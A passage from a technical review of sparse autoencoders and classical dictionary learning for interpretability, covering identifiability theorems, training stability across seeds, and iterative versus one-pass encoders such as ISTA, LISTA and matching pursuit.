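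These counts are sufficient, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. Hillar and Sommer point to computer experiments in which dictionary learning succeeded with less data than their estimates. Garfinkle and Hillar also show that most supports are unnecessary. If the 4,096 atoms are arranged in a circle, the 4,096 runs of 40 neighbours are enough. With 64 active atoms, one can arrange the dictionary in a square grid and use its 64 rows and 64 columns as supports. Each atom is then the only one that its row and column share, and these 128 supports are enough. The number of data vectors per support remains astronomical, though, because the pigeonhole argument must still cover every support that a rival dictionary might use.

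Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem also covers noise and a wrong guess at the number of atoms. If the noise is small enough, the error in the recovered atoms grows at most in proportion to it. Surplus atoms do more damage, because each one in the learned dictionary removes r − 1 true atoms from the guarantee, where r is the number of supports that each true atom belongs to. In the circular arrangement r is 40, so 105 surplus atoms, less than 3% of the dictionary, reduce the guarantee from 4,096 atoms to one. Actual recovery may be much better than the guarantee. But SAE researchers choose the number of latents without knowing how many features there are, so they cannot assume that the stronger version of the theorem applies.

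For a square dictionary, with n atoms in n dimensions, far less data is enough. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) proves that on the order of n·log n data vectors determine the dictionary if each coefficient is non-zero independently with a small probability. The coefficients of one atom across the dataset form one row of the code matrix. Because the dictionary is invertible, each of these rows is a linear combination of the rows of the data matrix. A mixture of two coefficient rows is denser than either, because it is non-zero almost wherever either of them is, so the sparsest combinations of the data rows are the true coefficient rows.

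This argument doesn't carry over to an overcomplete dictionary. A dataset with 768 dimensions has 768 rows, and 4,096 independent rows of coefficients cannot all be linear combinations of them, so no set of linear probes can read out every feature exactly. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* shows that similarly few data points can be enough without assuming random codes. If a fixed proportion of each code is zero, a number of points proportional to the number of atoms is enough. This result also excludes overcomplete dictionaries. The paper leaves those to future work, along with noise and non-negative coefficients, and SAEs involve all three.

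### One brain area reading another

Part of this theory came from a question about how areas of the cortex communicate. They are connected by bundles of nerve fibres, and a bundle often has far fewer fibres than the sending area has neurons. Genes guide the wiring only roughly, so the receiving area has no innate way to decode the signals. *Adaptive compressed sensing* (2009) proposed that each area unpacks such signals into a sparse code, computes with it and sends on a compressed version. Isely, Hillar and Sommer (2010) stated the mathematical problem in *Deciphering subsampled data*. The sender's signal is x = Ψa, where a is a sparse code, and the receiver must recover a from y = Φx without knowing Φ, Ψ or x.

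They applied ordinary sparse coding to y. Since y = (ΦΨ)a, the receiver should learn the combined dictionary ΦΨ, and its codes should match a up to order and scale. Twelve years later, the toy model of Elhage and colleagues had the same linear form, with a narrow layer storing a longer vector of sparse features.

Isely and colleagues tested the idea on artificial image patches, each made from eight known patterns and compressed from 256 numbers to 128. For one set of patterns, 95.4% of the learned codes used exactly the right eight, and removing the smallest coefficients raised this to 100%. With natural images, the learned atoms looked like noise because the compression had scrambled them, but correlating the codes with the uncompressed images revealed edge-like patterns. Hillar and Sommer concluded that visible structure in the atoms should not be the only test of success. Interpretability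 researchers follow the same principle when they judge a latent by the texts that activate it, although they have no known codes to compare it with.

### When training stops at the wrong dictionary

A uniqueness theorem describes the best solution but not how to find it. Spielman and colleagues proved uniqueness with about n·log n data vectors, but their algorithm, which solves a series of linear programs, is guaranteed to work only with about n²·log²n. The guarantee also requires codes with fewer than about √n active atoms, and they proved that algorithms of this kind fail when codes are much denser.

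In *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015) gave the first efficient algorithm for learning incoherent, overcomplete dictionaries that works almost up to the theoretical sparsity limit. This limit is of the order of √m active atoms in m dimensions, or about 28 in 768 dimensions before constants, so an SAE with 40 active latents is near or beyond it. They also observed that simple alternating minimisation, which had no such guarantee, outperformed the earlier algorithms that did. Schnass, in *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD*, studied when the true dictionary is a local minimum of the K-SVD objective, and Gribonval and Schnass had earlier done the same for the L1 objective. These results are local, so they don't establish whether training from a random start will reach the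 true dictionary.

Interpretability researchers studied this question for SAEs in 2025. Cui and colleagues proved that an SAE with tied weights is guaranteed to recover the true features only if the features are extremely sparse, the SAE's activations are sparse and it has enough latents. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, covered a wider family of methods and cited Spielman and colleagues for the classical theory. They proved that several solutions can have zero reconstruction loss, and gave an example that recovers none of the true features.

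An SAE can reconstruct its inputs exactly without learning the true features. Suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with non-negative coefficients, and an SAE has three latents with atoms (1, 1)/√2, (1, −1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2. Its encoder uses the same three directions, followed by a ReLU. This SAE reconstructs every combination of the features with at most two active latents, but none of its atoms matches a feature. When an input contains both features, the true code also has two active entries, so only inputs with a single feature provide evidence against the SAE. On those inputs it uses two latents where the true code has one active entry. An L1 penalty would be higher for this SAE than for the true code on such inputs, but a TopK SAE that allows two active latents would not penalize the difference. The ambiguity that Tang and colleagues describe therefore concerns reconstruction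 loss alone, whereas the classical theorems also require the alternative dictionary's codes to be as sparse as the true ones.

Training can also stop at a solution that does not minimize the training loss. Tang and colleagues consider two latents and the same two features, which never appear together. One latent responds equally to both features and reconstructs each as (½, ½), while the other never activates. The total squared error is 1. A single latent cannot do better, and the inactive latent receives no gradient, so training cannot activate it. At such a point, which they call a spurious partial minimum, changing the encoder or the decoder alone cannot reduce the loss as long as each latent keeps responding to the same features. They proved that one exists for every achievable assignment of features to latents in which some latent responds to more than one feature.

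The proof doesn't address how often training ends at such points. The theory also relies on an approximation in which features appear one at a time. The approximation's error bound is informative only if most inputs contain no features. Tang and colleagues' own synthetic benchmark is far from meeting that condition, with about ten of 1,000 features active on average.

Their experiments give more direct support. Restarting inactive latents lowered the final loss of an SAE trained on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, as one would expect if training had been stuck. They also tried "feature anchoring", which pulls some latents towards directions the researcher already knows. It raised a TopK SAE's recovery of the remaining features from 84.9% to 87.6% on the synthetic benchmark.

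### What agreement between runs can show

If the data fix the dictionary and training finds it, then runs with different random seeds must agree. Where they disagree, at most one of them can have found the true features. Agreement is weaker evidence, because runs can agree without having found the true features. Principal component analysis returns the same directions every time because its constraints leave only one solution, but those directions need not match any feature. Two SAEs can also make the same mistake, such as merging two features that always occur together.

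Vision scientists had an informal version of this test. Garfinkle and Hillar note that many algorithms, trained on different sets of natural images, learned similar wave-like atoms, which suggested the atoms were in some sense canonical. Early results for SAEs were less encouraging. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed. For SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the latents had a counterpart in the other run. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent across seeds than TopK SAEs. Later that year, Song and colleagues argued that interpretability research should prioritize consistency, and reported a mean similarity of 0.80 between the matched atoms of TopK SAEs trained on language model activations.

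The first figure is the share of latents that pass a threshold, and the second is an average over all matched pairs. A common threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.7. Chance cannot explain a match that good, because among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the best match for a given direction has a similarity of only about 0.14. But a similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees between two matched atoms, so only about half of one atom's squared length may lie along the other.

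In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested the stability of individual latents by training 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active at once. For each latent of one SAE, they counted how often the others had a match above 0.7. The average was about 75%, but few latents were close to it. Most recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

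The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and tended to respond to surface patterns. Automatically generated explanations contained the word "substring" for 38.9% of unstable latents and 11.3% of stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four unstable latents for every stable one to compensate for the difference in frequency, but switching off the unstable group still had a much smaller effect on both the reconstruction and the model's predictions.

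The individual unstable atoms differed from run to run, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space. A subspace fitted to the unstable atoms of one run also described those of another run well. We would expect this from the example of the two inseparable features, where each run finds the same plane but picks its own pair of atoms within it. The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, because the shared region is large. Its effective dimension is 59–65% of that of the full space, and even a random subspace of that size would contain about 60% of an average vector's squared length.

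Gerasimov and colleagues also built new SAEs from the atoms that recurred most often across runs. After brief further training, these SAEs reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. With more training, some of the atoms drifted towards less reproducible directions, so unstable latents seem to be somewhat useful rather than simply noise.

### Making runs agree

Researchers can increase agreement between training runs by restricting what an SAE may learn. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a small penalty on the squared weights of TopK SAEs trained on the language model Pythia-70M. The share of live latents common to three runs rose from under 2% to about 35%, counting latents as matched only if both their encoder and decoder directions matched.

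With 40 active latents per input, the penalty also cut the number of live latents by about 90%, from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared latents therefore grew much less than the percentage shared, from fewer than about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from a better effective dictionary size. They did not compare the result with an unpenalised SAE of about that size, which would have tested this.

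Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025, require each atom to lie in the convex hull of the data, meaning that it is a weighted average of data points with non-negative weights that add up to 1. This ties the atoms to the data, which stay the same between runs, and Fel and colleagues found that it made dictionaries more stable.

The restriction can also exclude the true features. Suppose two features with orthogonal directions always appear together, and neither is ever more than twice as strong as the other. Every average of the data then points at least about 27 degrees away from both features. An archetypal SAE could return the same atoms on every run and miss both features each time. Fel and colleagues also proposed a relaxed version that lets atoms lie slightly outside the data's convex hull, which reduces the problem but weakens the constraint.

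### Stable atoms with unstable codes

All the comparisons so far concern dictionaries, but Nelson and colleagues point out that two runs can learn the same dictionary and still assign different codes to the same input. For example, a dictionary might contain the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The first two can represent any point in the plane, and so can the last two. Two SAEs with this dictionary could therefore produce the same reconstructions, one using the first pair and the other using the second, with no active latent in common.

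Nelson and colleagues' impossibility theorem builds on this example to prove that, for some dictionaries, any encoder has an equally accurate alternative with different supports. The proof uses an extreme dictionary whose atoms all lie in a k-dimensional subspace. The dictionaries of trained SAEs are nothing like that. The theorem therefore shows that stable atoms don't guarantee stable codes, but whether real codes are unstable has to be measured.

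To find conditions under which the codes do agree, Nelson and colleagues use an approximate version of the restricted isometry property (RIP), limited to observed supports. It takes two independent inputs, combines the supports of their codes and requires D nearly to preserve lengths for all codes on the combined support. They prove that two SAEs that meet this condition have nearly the same dictionaries and codes, up to order and sign, if three further requirements hold:

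- Both SAEs reconstruct almost every input with a small error.
- The supports are varied enough that any atom can be the only one that two inputs share, and no two atoms always occur together.
- For each support, the coefficients vary freely over a region of positive volume.

The difference between the two SAEs shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does.

Much of this has a precedent in Garfinkle and Hillar's 2016 theorem, which also imposes its condition on the dictionary only for unions of two supports that occur in the data. They give an example in which this identifies a dictionary that fails the full spark condition. Their singleton intersection property plays the same role as the requirement of varied supports. Nelson and colleagues cite Spielman and colleagues and the K-SVD algorithm, but not Garfinkle and Hillar, Hillar and Sommer, or the 2006 uniqueness theorem, so they rediscovered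 part of the older result. They added a version that one can estimate from a trained SAE and use as a training penalty.

While formalising their proof in the proof checker Lean, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Nelson and colleagues found that their original assumption about the coefficients was too weak. The proof needs a varied batch of inputs that share a support in the first SAE and also share one in the second. Hillar and Sommer had already guaranteed such a batch through the pigeonhole argument, which requires an enormous dataset. Nelson and colleagues instead assume unlimited data, and they repair the proof by requiring the coefficients to fill a region of positive volume.

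They turn the approximate RIP into a training penalty. For each input, they take the 2k latents with the largest coefficients before the sparsity step and penalise the squared similarities between those latents' atoms. With k = 40 and 768 dimensions, random atoms would give a value of about 0.10. On Pythia-160M, an ordinary TopK SAE had a value of 0.183 and a similar SAE trained with the penalty had 0.114, so the selected atoms became almost as distinct as random directions. This is still a loose form of isometry, since the RIP constant δ is about 0.75 even for 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions. The penalty also controls an average, while the theorem requires a bound that holds for almost every pair of inputs.

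The penalty is one of three changes they made to the TopK SAE. They also let coefficients be negative, which removes the need for pairs of opposite atoms, and tried an encoder that refines its code in several steps. They call the SAE with signed coefficients and the penalty an identifiable SAE (iSAE). To compare runs, they matched the atoms one to one and measured the average similarity of the matched atoms and the overlap of the supports, which is the number of latents active in both codes divided by the number active in either. The table gives the results for the language model Pythia-160M and the vision model DINOv2.

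| SAE | Pythia: atom similarity | Pythia: support overlap | Pythia: error | DINOv2: atom similarity | DINOv2: support overlap | DINOv2: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.217 |
| TopK with signed coefficients | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.235 |
| iSAE | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.237 |
| iSAE with multi-step encoder | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 | 0.807 | 0.356 | 0.191 |

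With 40 active latents, an overlap of 0.398 means that two runs share about 23 of them on a typical input, even though their atoms match fairly well. The iSAE raises this to about 28. On Pythia, signed coefficients alone give about 31, so the penalty reduces the gain there, but on DINOv2 it accounts for most of the improvement. The multi-step encoder has the lowest error on both models, but also the lowest agreement. The iSAE is more stable than the standard SAE on both models, with slightly larger error, but the results don't show the three changes working together on either model.

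On synthetic data the three changes do work together. With 4,096 random atoms, the full combination reached an overlap of 0.997, compared with 0.113 for the TopK SAE. The comparison puts TopK at a disadvantage, because the synthetic coefficients are positive or negative with equal probability. A non-negative SAE would need 8,192 latents to represent both directions of every atom, but this one had only 4,096. The synthetic data are also exactly sparse and free of noise. On real activations the SAEs left 15–24% of the squared length unexplained, and the theorem guarantees close agreement only when that error is small.

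Nelson and colleagues also recomputed the codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, which solves a new problem for each input. On the random synthetic atoms, this raised the overlap between the signed TopK SAE's codes from different runs from 0.487 to 0.914, so the simple encoder had been limiting agreement. On Pythia and DINOv2, the recomputed codes agreed less across runs than the encoder's own codes for every version of the SAE. Two simple encoders may agree partly because they make similar approximations, so the more stable code is not necessarily more accurate.

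## Can a single pass through an encoder find the right code?

An SAE's encoder computes each latent separately, by taking one weighted sum of the input, adding a constant and applying a threshold. When atoms overlap, the evidence for one atom depends on which others are active, and separate computations cannot take that into account. The older algorithms make atoms compete to explain the input, usually over many steps.

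### Why atoms must compete

With the same atoms as before, d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (0, 1) and d3 = (0.6, 0.8), the input d3 has inner products of 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so the two absent features look partly present. An SAE with tied weights, which reuses the atoms as encoder weights, can suppress the wrong latents only with thresholds. Latent 2 must stay off for d3 and latent 3 must stay off for d2, so both need a threshold of at least 0.8. Even at exactly 0.8, each latent does not activate for its own feature at any strength below 0.8, and the input d3 gets a coefficient of 0.2 instead of 1.

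Free encoder weights do better. If latent 3 has weights (1, 1) and a bias of −1, it gives 0 for d1, 0 for d2 and 0.4 for d3. Multiplying the weights and the bias by 2.5 turns the 0.4 into the correct value of 1. But this works only near full strength. At strength 0.7, d3 gives 0.98 − 1 before the multiplication, which is negative, so the latent does not activate when it should. At strength 1.5, d1 gives 0.5 before the multiplication, so the latent activates when it should not.

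No other weights solve the problem. Latent 3 must respond to d3 however faint it is, so its bias cannot be negative. It must also stay inactive for d1 and d2 at every strength, so its bias cannot be positive, and its weights w must satisfy w·d1 ≤ 0 and w·d2 ≤ 0. The bias is therefore zero. Since d3 = 0.6·d1 + 0.8·d2, w·d3 ≤ 0 too, and the latent never responds to d3.

Statisticians call the missing step "explaining away". Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, illustrate it with wet grass, which rain or a sprinkler could have caused. If the roof is also wet, rain becomes more likely. Since rain would account for the wet grass, the sprinkler becomes less likely, even though the roof is no direct evidence about it. Similarly, once d3 accounts for the input (0.6, 0.8), nothing remains for d1 and d2 to explain.

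### Inference in many steps

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA), which Daubechies and colleagues analysed in 2004, solves the L1 problem by repeated small corrections. It minimises ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the factor ½ only simplifies the algebra. Each step computes the residual x − Dz, the part of the input that the current code leaves unexplained, and raises each coefficient in proportion to the inner product of its atom with that residual. It then shrinks all coefficients by a fixed amount and sets those that would cross zero to zero. For non-negative codes, one step is

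z ← ReLU(z + ηDᵀ(x − Dz) − ηλ),

where η is the step size.

With x = d3, η = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the first step from z = 0 gives (0.25, 0.35, 0.45), so all three atoms are active and together already explain most of the input. Each later step subtracts 0.05 from every coefficient, while the residual soon adds back only about 0.044 for d1, 0.042 for d2 and 0.06 for d3. The coefficient of d3 therefore grows and the other two shrink. The coefficient of d1 reaches zero at step 42 and that of d2 at step 46, after which the code approaches (0, 0, 0.9). The L1 penalty makes the last coefficient 0.9 instead of 1.

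ISTA always reaches the minimum, but slowly. FISTA, which Beck and Teboulle published in 2009, extrapolates from the last two codes before each step. This guarantees that after t steps, the gap between the objective and its minimum shrinks like 1/t², compared with 1/t for ISTA.

At each step, orthogonal matching pursuit (1993) picks the atom with the largest inner product with the residual, then refits all the coefficients by least squares. For the input d3, it finishes in one step. The refitting matters when several atoms are active. For x = 0.5·d2 + d3 = (0.6, 1.3), with only positive coefficients allowed, the inner products with d1, d2 and d3 are 0.6, 1.3 and 1.4, so d3 is picked first, with a coefficient of 1.4. The residual is then (−0.24, 0.18), and d2 is picked second, with a coefficient of 0.18. Plain matching pursuit keeps these values, so the coefficient of d3 includes part of the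 contribution of d2. The orthogonal version refits them to the true values, 1 for d3 and 0.5 for d2. ISTA can remove an atom that was wrongly picked, but neither version of matching pursuit can. For the input d1 + d2, both wrongly start with d3 and have to keep it.

The neuroscience version is the locally competitive algorithm, which Rozell, Johnson, Baraniuk and Olshausen proposed in 2008 as something a circuit of neurons could compute. Each atom has a neuron with an internal state u_i, which follows

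τ·du_i/dt = d_i·x − u_i − Σ (d_i·d_j)·z_j, summed over all j ≠ i, with z_i = ReLU(u_i − λ).

The input drives each neuron in proportion to its match with that neuron's atom, each neuron's state leaks away over time, and active neurons inhibit the others in proportion to the overlap of their atoms. Neurons with states below the threshold λ do not inhibit others, and neurons with orthogonal atoms do not interact. For x = d3 and λ = 0.1, the circuit settles with z3 = 0.9. The third neuron then inhibits the first by 0.54 and the second by 0.72, reducing their states from 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.06 and 0.08, below the threshold. The circuit finds the same code as ISTA because it minimises the same objective.

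### From many steps to one

When ISTA starts from z = 0, its first step gives ReLU(ηDᵀx − ηλ). This is an SAE encoder with weights ηDᵀ and bias −ηλ. Training may find better weights and biases, but the encoder stops before the first step in which atoms inhibit one another, because the inhibition term, −ηDᵀDz, is zero when z = 0.

TopK SAEs add a limited form of competition by keeping only the k largest values. In the example above, a TopK SAE with tied weights and k = 1 correctly chooses d3 at every strength. With k = 2 it also activates d2, because it ranks the original inner products without first subtracting d3's contribution from the input.

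In 2010, Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun looked for a compromise between one step and hundreds. Their learned ISTA (LISTA) runs a fixed, small number of steps of the form

z ← S(Bx + Wz),

where S is the shrinking operation. In ISTA, B is ηDᵀ and W is the identity matrix minus ηDᵀD. LISTA learns both matrices and the thresholds by gradient descent. Gregor and LeCun trained it to reproduce the codes of a slow solver, and they presented approximate explaining away as its advantage over earlier one-pass predictors. Later versions can do without the solver. *Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized Inference* (2026), for example, describes an encoder that starts from ISTA's own values and then learns by minimising the sparse coding loss directly.

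According to Barin-Pacela and colleagues, LISTA matches the quality of FISTA with 10 to 20 steps instead of more than 100. But LISTA scales poorly to language models because its matrix W has an entry for every pair of latents. An SAE with 16,384 latents on the 2,304-dimensional activations of Gemma-2-2B has about 38 million encoder weights, while W alone would have 268 million.

Competition does not strictly require repetition, since a deeper encoder can also provide it. For inputs with non-negative entries x1 and x2, let latent 3 compute

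t = x2/0.8 − ReLU(x2/0.8 − x1/0.6),

which is the smaller of x1/0.6 and x2/0.8. It is 0 for d1 and d2, and it equals the strength of d3 however faint that is. Latents 1 and 2 then take what is left, x1 − 0.6t and x2 − 0.8t. This encoder returns the non-negative code with the smallest L1 norm for every such input, using one more layer than an SAE has. It also inherits the mistakes of L1 minimisation, such as coding d1 + d2 as 0.25·d1 + 1.25·d3.

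### The amortisation gap

The amortisation gap, a term from variational inference, is the difference between the code an encoder produces and the best code for the same dictionary. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2025) proved that an SAE cannot avoid this gap when there are more features than dimensions.

Suppose an encoder ReLU(Wx) returned the correct code for every input with one or two active features. Let p_ij be the value of latent i before the ReLU when only feature j is active, with strength 1. Then p_ii must be 1, and p_ij must be zero or negative for every other feature j. When i and j are both active with strength 1, the pre-ReLU value of latent i is 1 + p_ij, which must equal 1, so p_ij is zero. The matrix WD is therefore the n × n identity, which has rank n. But D maps the features into m dimensions,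 so WD has rank at most m, which is less than n. The printed proof leaves out biases, but adding them would not help if strengths vary, because a latent that must return t for its own feature at every strength t needs a bias of zero.

The theorem concerns perfect recovery of every sparse code, which few researchers need. O'Neill and colleagues point out that it is compatible with earlier results, by Rangamani and colleagues in 2018 and Nguyen and colleagues in 2019, in which a one-layer encoder recovers most randomly drawn codes after starting close to the true dictionary. The theorem shows that a gap exists but not how large it is. Vafaii and colleagues extended it to on-or-off features observed with noise. If a feature's atom overlaps another without being parallel to it, no function of a single weighted sum gives the exact probability that the feature is present. This result covers ReLU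 and JumpReLU encoders, but not TopK encoders, where each latent depends on the values of all the others.

To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated data from 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. They compared an SAE with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is an encoder with at least one extra layer, and with sparse coding, which optimises the code for each input separately. They scored each method by matching each true feature with one latent and averaging the correlations, so a perfect score is 1. When they gave every method the true dictionary, the MLP scored almost 10% higher than the SAE, and sparse coding scored highest. When the methods had to learn the dictionary too, sparse coding recovered the codes over 10% better than the others, and both sparse coding and the MLP learned dictionaries about 10% closer to the true one than the SAE did. With 1,000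 features in 200 dimensions, the MLP's lead over the SAE was slightly larger. O'Neill and colleagues drew the coefficients from a normal distribution, so half were negative. A ReLU encoder with one latent per feature cannot output negative values, which probably explains part of why it scored lower than sparse coding.

O'Neill and colleagues also trained three dictionaries of 16,896 atoms each on activations from GPT-2, using an SAE, an MLP encoder and the locally competitive algorithm with 100 steps per batch. GPT-4o wrote an explanation of each latent, and a second instance used the explanation to predict which texts would activate the latent. The median score was 0.83 for the MLP and about 0.6 for the other two. This is evidence against the worry of Bricken and colleagues that a stronger encoder would find unnatural features, although a latent that is easy to explain need not be one the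 model uses. The result does not favour per-input inference, and the locally competitive algorithm also had the highest reconstruction error, but O'Neill and colleagues suspect that they trained it poorly.

These researchers already knew about the problem and its remedies. Their paper cites LISTA and the classical pursuit algorithms, and a team at Google DeepMind had recomputed SAE codes with a pursuit algorithm in 2024. Interpretability researchers therefore learned this lesson from the older literature, about fifteen years after LISTA, rather than rediscovering it.

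### Wrong encoder or wrong dictionary?

A poor code can come from a poor encoder or from a poor dictionary, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues designed experiments to tell them apart. They generated sparse vectors of features and mixed them linearly into fewer dimensions. The first feature occurred only with features from the first half of the vector in the training data, and only with features from the second half in the test data. The task was to tell from the code whether the first feature's strength exceeded 0.5. An encoder that had learned to use the features that usually occurred with the first as evidence for it would fail, while a method that solved for each input's code from scratch would not depend on which combinations had appeared in training.

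As a control, they ran FISTA with the true dictionary. It classified the new combinations correctly about 97% of the time, whether there were 50 features or 10,000, so the task was solvable. They also alternated between FISTA and dictionary updates, the classical way of learning a dictionary. With up to 500 features, this method reached 92% accuracy, compared with 83% for a linear classifier on the raw data. With 10,000 features, the method's correlation score fell to about 0.3. The SAE codes gave no consistent advantage over the raw data at any size.

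The decisive test kept the dictionary of a trained SAE and replaced only its encoder, using FISTA instead. Scores were about 0.15 to 0.4 either way, while classical dictionary learning reached about 0.75 to 0.95. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is the bottleneck. With 5,000 features, the learned atoms had a cosine similarity of only 0.2 to 0.35 with the true ones, which no inference method can make up for.

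The results in their own appendix are more mixed. With 100 features, the encoder was the weak part of the TopK SAE. The SAE's atoms had an average similarity of 0.93 with the true atoms, but only about half of the latents its encoder activated were correct. FISTA on this dictionary scored 0.87 on the new combinations before any further learning. In a separate experiment of the same size, the codes from the SAE's own encoder levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45, even on familiar combinations. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs activated about 90% of all latents when only 10 of 100 features were present. Training puts little pressure on an SAE to learn the right atoms if its codes are not sparse, so the results for these two reflect that training set-up more than SAEs in general.

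The collapse at large sizes may also be due to too little training data. The experiments that varied the number of features used 5,000 training examples with 10 active features each, so with 5,000 features, each one appeared about ten times on average. Classical dictionary learning needed about 1,000 examples for 100 features, or about 100 appearances each. Researchers train SAEs for language models on hundreds of millions of activations, though the rarest features may appear just as few times.

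Adding capacity to the encoder did not solve the problem of new combinations. In a small example with three features in two dimensions, Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained an SAE on features 1 and 2 together and on features 2 and 3 together. With an extra encoder layer, the SAE recovered these combinations almost perfectly, but it described inputs containing features 1 and 3 using the combinations it had already seen.

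On real activations, they could compare only how useful the codes were, because nobody knows the true features. For eight text datasets, they trained classifiers on codes of activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Average accuracy was 95.79% for classical dictionary learning with 16,384 atoms, 94.63% for a TopK SAE of the same size and 95.62% for the raw activations. Dictionary learning beat the SAE on all eight datasets, but beat the raw activations by less than 0.2 points on average. The two methods differ in both dictionary and inference, so the result does not show which of these limits the SAE. The test also did not hold out any combinations of features. Classification is a lenient test of codes, as Coates and Ng found in 2011 with simple image encoders.

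*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) reached the opposite diagnosis by a similar exchange. An expander SAE is a TopK SAE in which each atom has only d non-zero entries, at randomly chosen positions that stay fixed during training. This saves storage but makes the atoms less flexible. Mendoza-Smith compared expander SAEs with ordinary SAEs that had the same number of learned values and therefore far fewer atoms. He scored each SAE by how much of the language model's performance remained when the reconstruction replaced the activation. A score of 1 means no loss, and 0 means the same performance as replacing the activation with zeros.

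| Model | SAE | Own encoder | Matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | expander, d = 30 | 0.707 | 0.765 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | ordinary, 240 atoms | 0.767 | 0.772 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | expander, d = 102 | 0.758 | 0.798 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | ordinary, 816 atoms | 0.873 | 0.880 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | expander, d = 30 | 0.894 | 0.914 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | ordinary, 240 atoms | 0.906 | 0.909 |

With d = 30, running orthogonal matching pursuit on the unchanged dictionaries cut the difference on Llama from 0.060 to 0.007, and on Qwen it put the expander SAE slightly ahead. Mendoza-Smith concludes that the encoder causes most of the difference. But with d = 102, the difference on Llama fell only from 0.115 to 0.082, so most of it remained. The ordinary SAEs in this comparison gained little because they had fewer atoms than the model has dimensions, which leaves less overlap for a better method to resolve.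 An ordinary SAE with 4,096 atoms in the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70M gained much more, and its relative reconstruction error fell from 0.343 to 0.270.

One of these experiments shows how much competition matters. For an expander SAE with d = 7, the encoder's error was 0.570. Choosing all 64 atoms at once by their inner products and then refitting the coefficients reduced the error to 0.546. Choosing them one at a time and updating the residual after each choice reduced it to 0.458, so almost four fifths of the total improvement came from choosing the atoms in sequence.

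The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measure different things. Mendoza-Smith measured reconstruction, which can be good even when the atoms are wrong. Matching pursuit is designed to improve it. Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured whether the codes match the true features, which requires the right atoms. The expander SAEs also have tied encoders, which leaves more room for improvement, and were tested on data from the training distribution.

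Tests that replace the encoder only after training also underestimate its influence, because the dictionary was learned from the original encoder's codes. Vafaii and colleagues tested this with BeFOND, a method that has no encoder and instead has latents inhibit one another over repeated steps during training. On synthetic data, removing the interactions between latents made the learned dictionary worse, and the effect was larger when features overlapped more.

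But repeated steps are not enough. Vafaii and colleagues tested whether changing latents in Gemma-2-2B, with 524,288 latents, could alter one attribute of an entity without affecting the others. BeFOND scored 0.827, and the best SAE trained on the same amount of data scored 0.748. A second iterative method, which updated its dictionary with the standard optimiser Adam, scored only 0.685. BeFOND's lead does not come from inference alone, because it also changes how the dictionary learns to compensate for the slow learning of rare features.

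### Matching pursuit as an encoder

If the encoder shapes the dictionary, it makes sense to train with a better encoder from the start. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built an SAE whose encoder runs matching pursuit for a fixed number of steps, and trained the dictionary by gradient descent through all of them. They designed it for hierarchical concepts, where a general feature such as "animal" may be orthogonal to the specific features below it, while the specific features overlap with each other. The first step can pick the general feature, and later steps can pick finer ones from the residual. On synthetic trees of features, this SAE preserved the structure both within and between levels, and the standard designs did not. Users can also add steps after training, and no step increases the reconstruction error.

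The encoder never refits its coefficients, so they have the same bias as those of plain matching pursuit. Each new residual is orthogonal only to the last atom picked, although Costa and colleagues observed that it was often nearly orthogonal to the earlier atoms too.

The advantage did not carry over to a language model in the first public test. Chanin (2025), in *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, trained SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B and compared them at equal sparsity. The matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations better than the standard ones, but simple classifiers using one or 16 of their latents did worse. They also showed more feature absorption, in which a latent for a general feature stays off in cases that a more specific latent already covers. Absorption reduces the number of active latents, so a more powerful encoder may be better at exploiting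 it. Chanin calls the test informal, but it supports a version of the worry about encoders that are too strong. Besides extracting information the network cannot use, they may satisfy the training objective in ways that make latents less useful.

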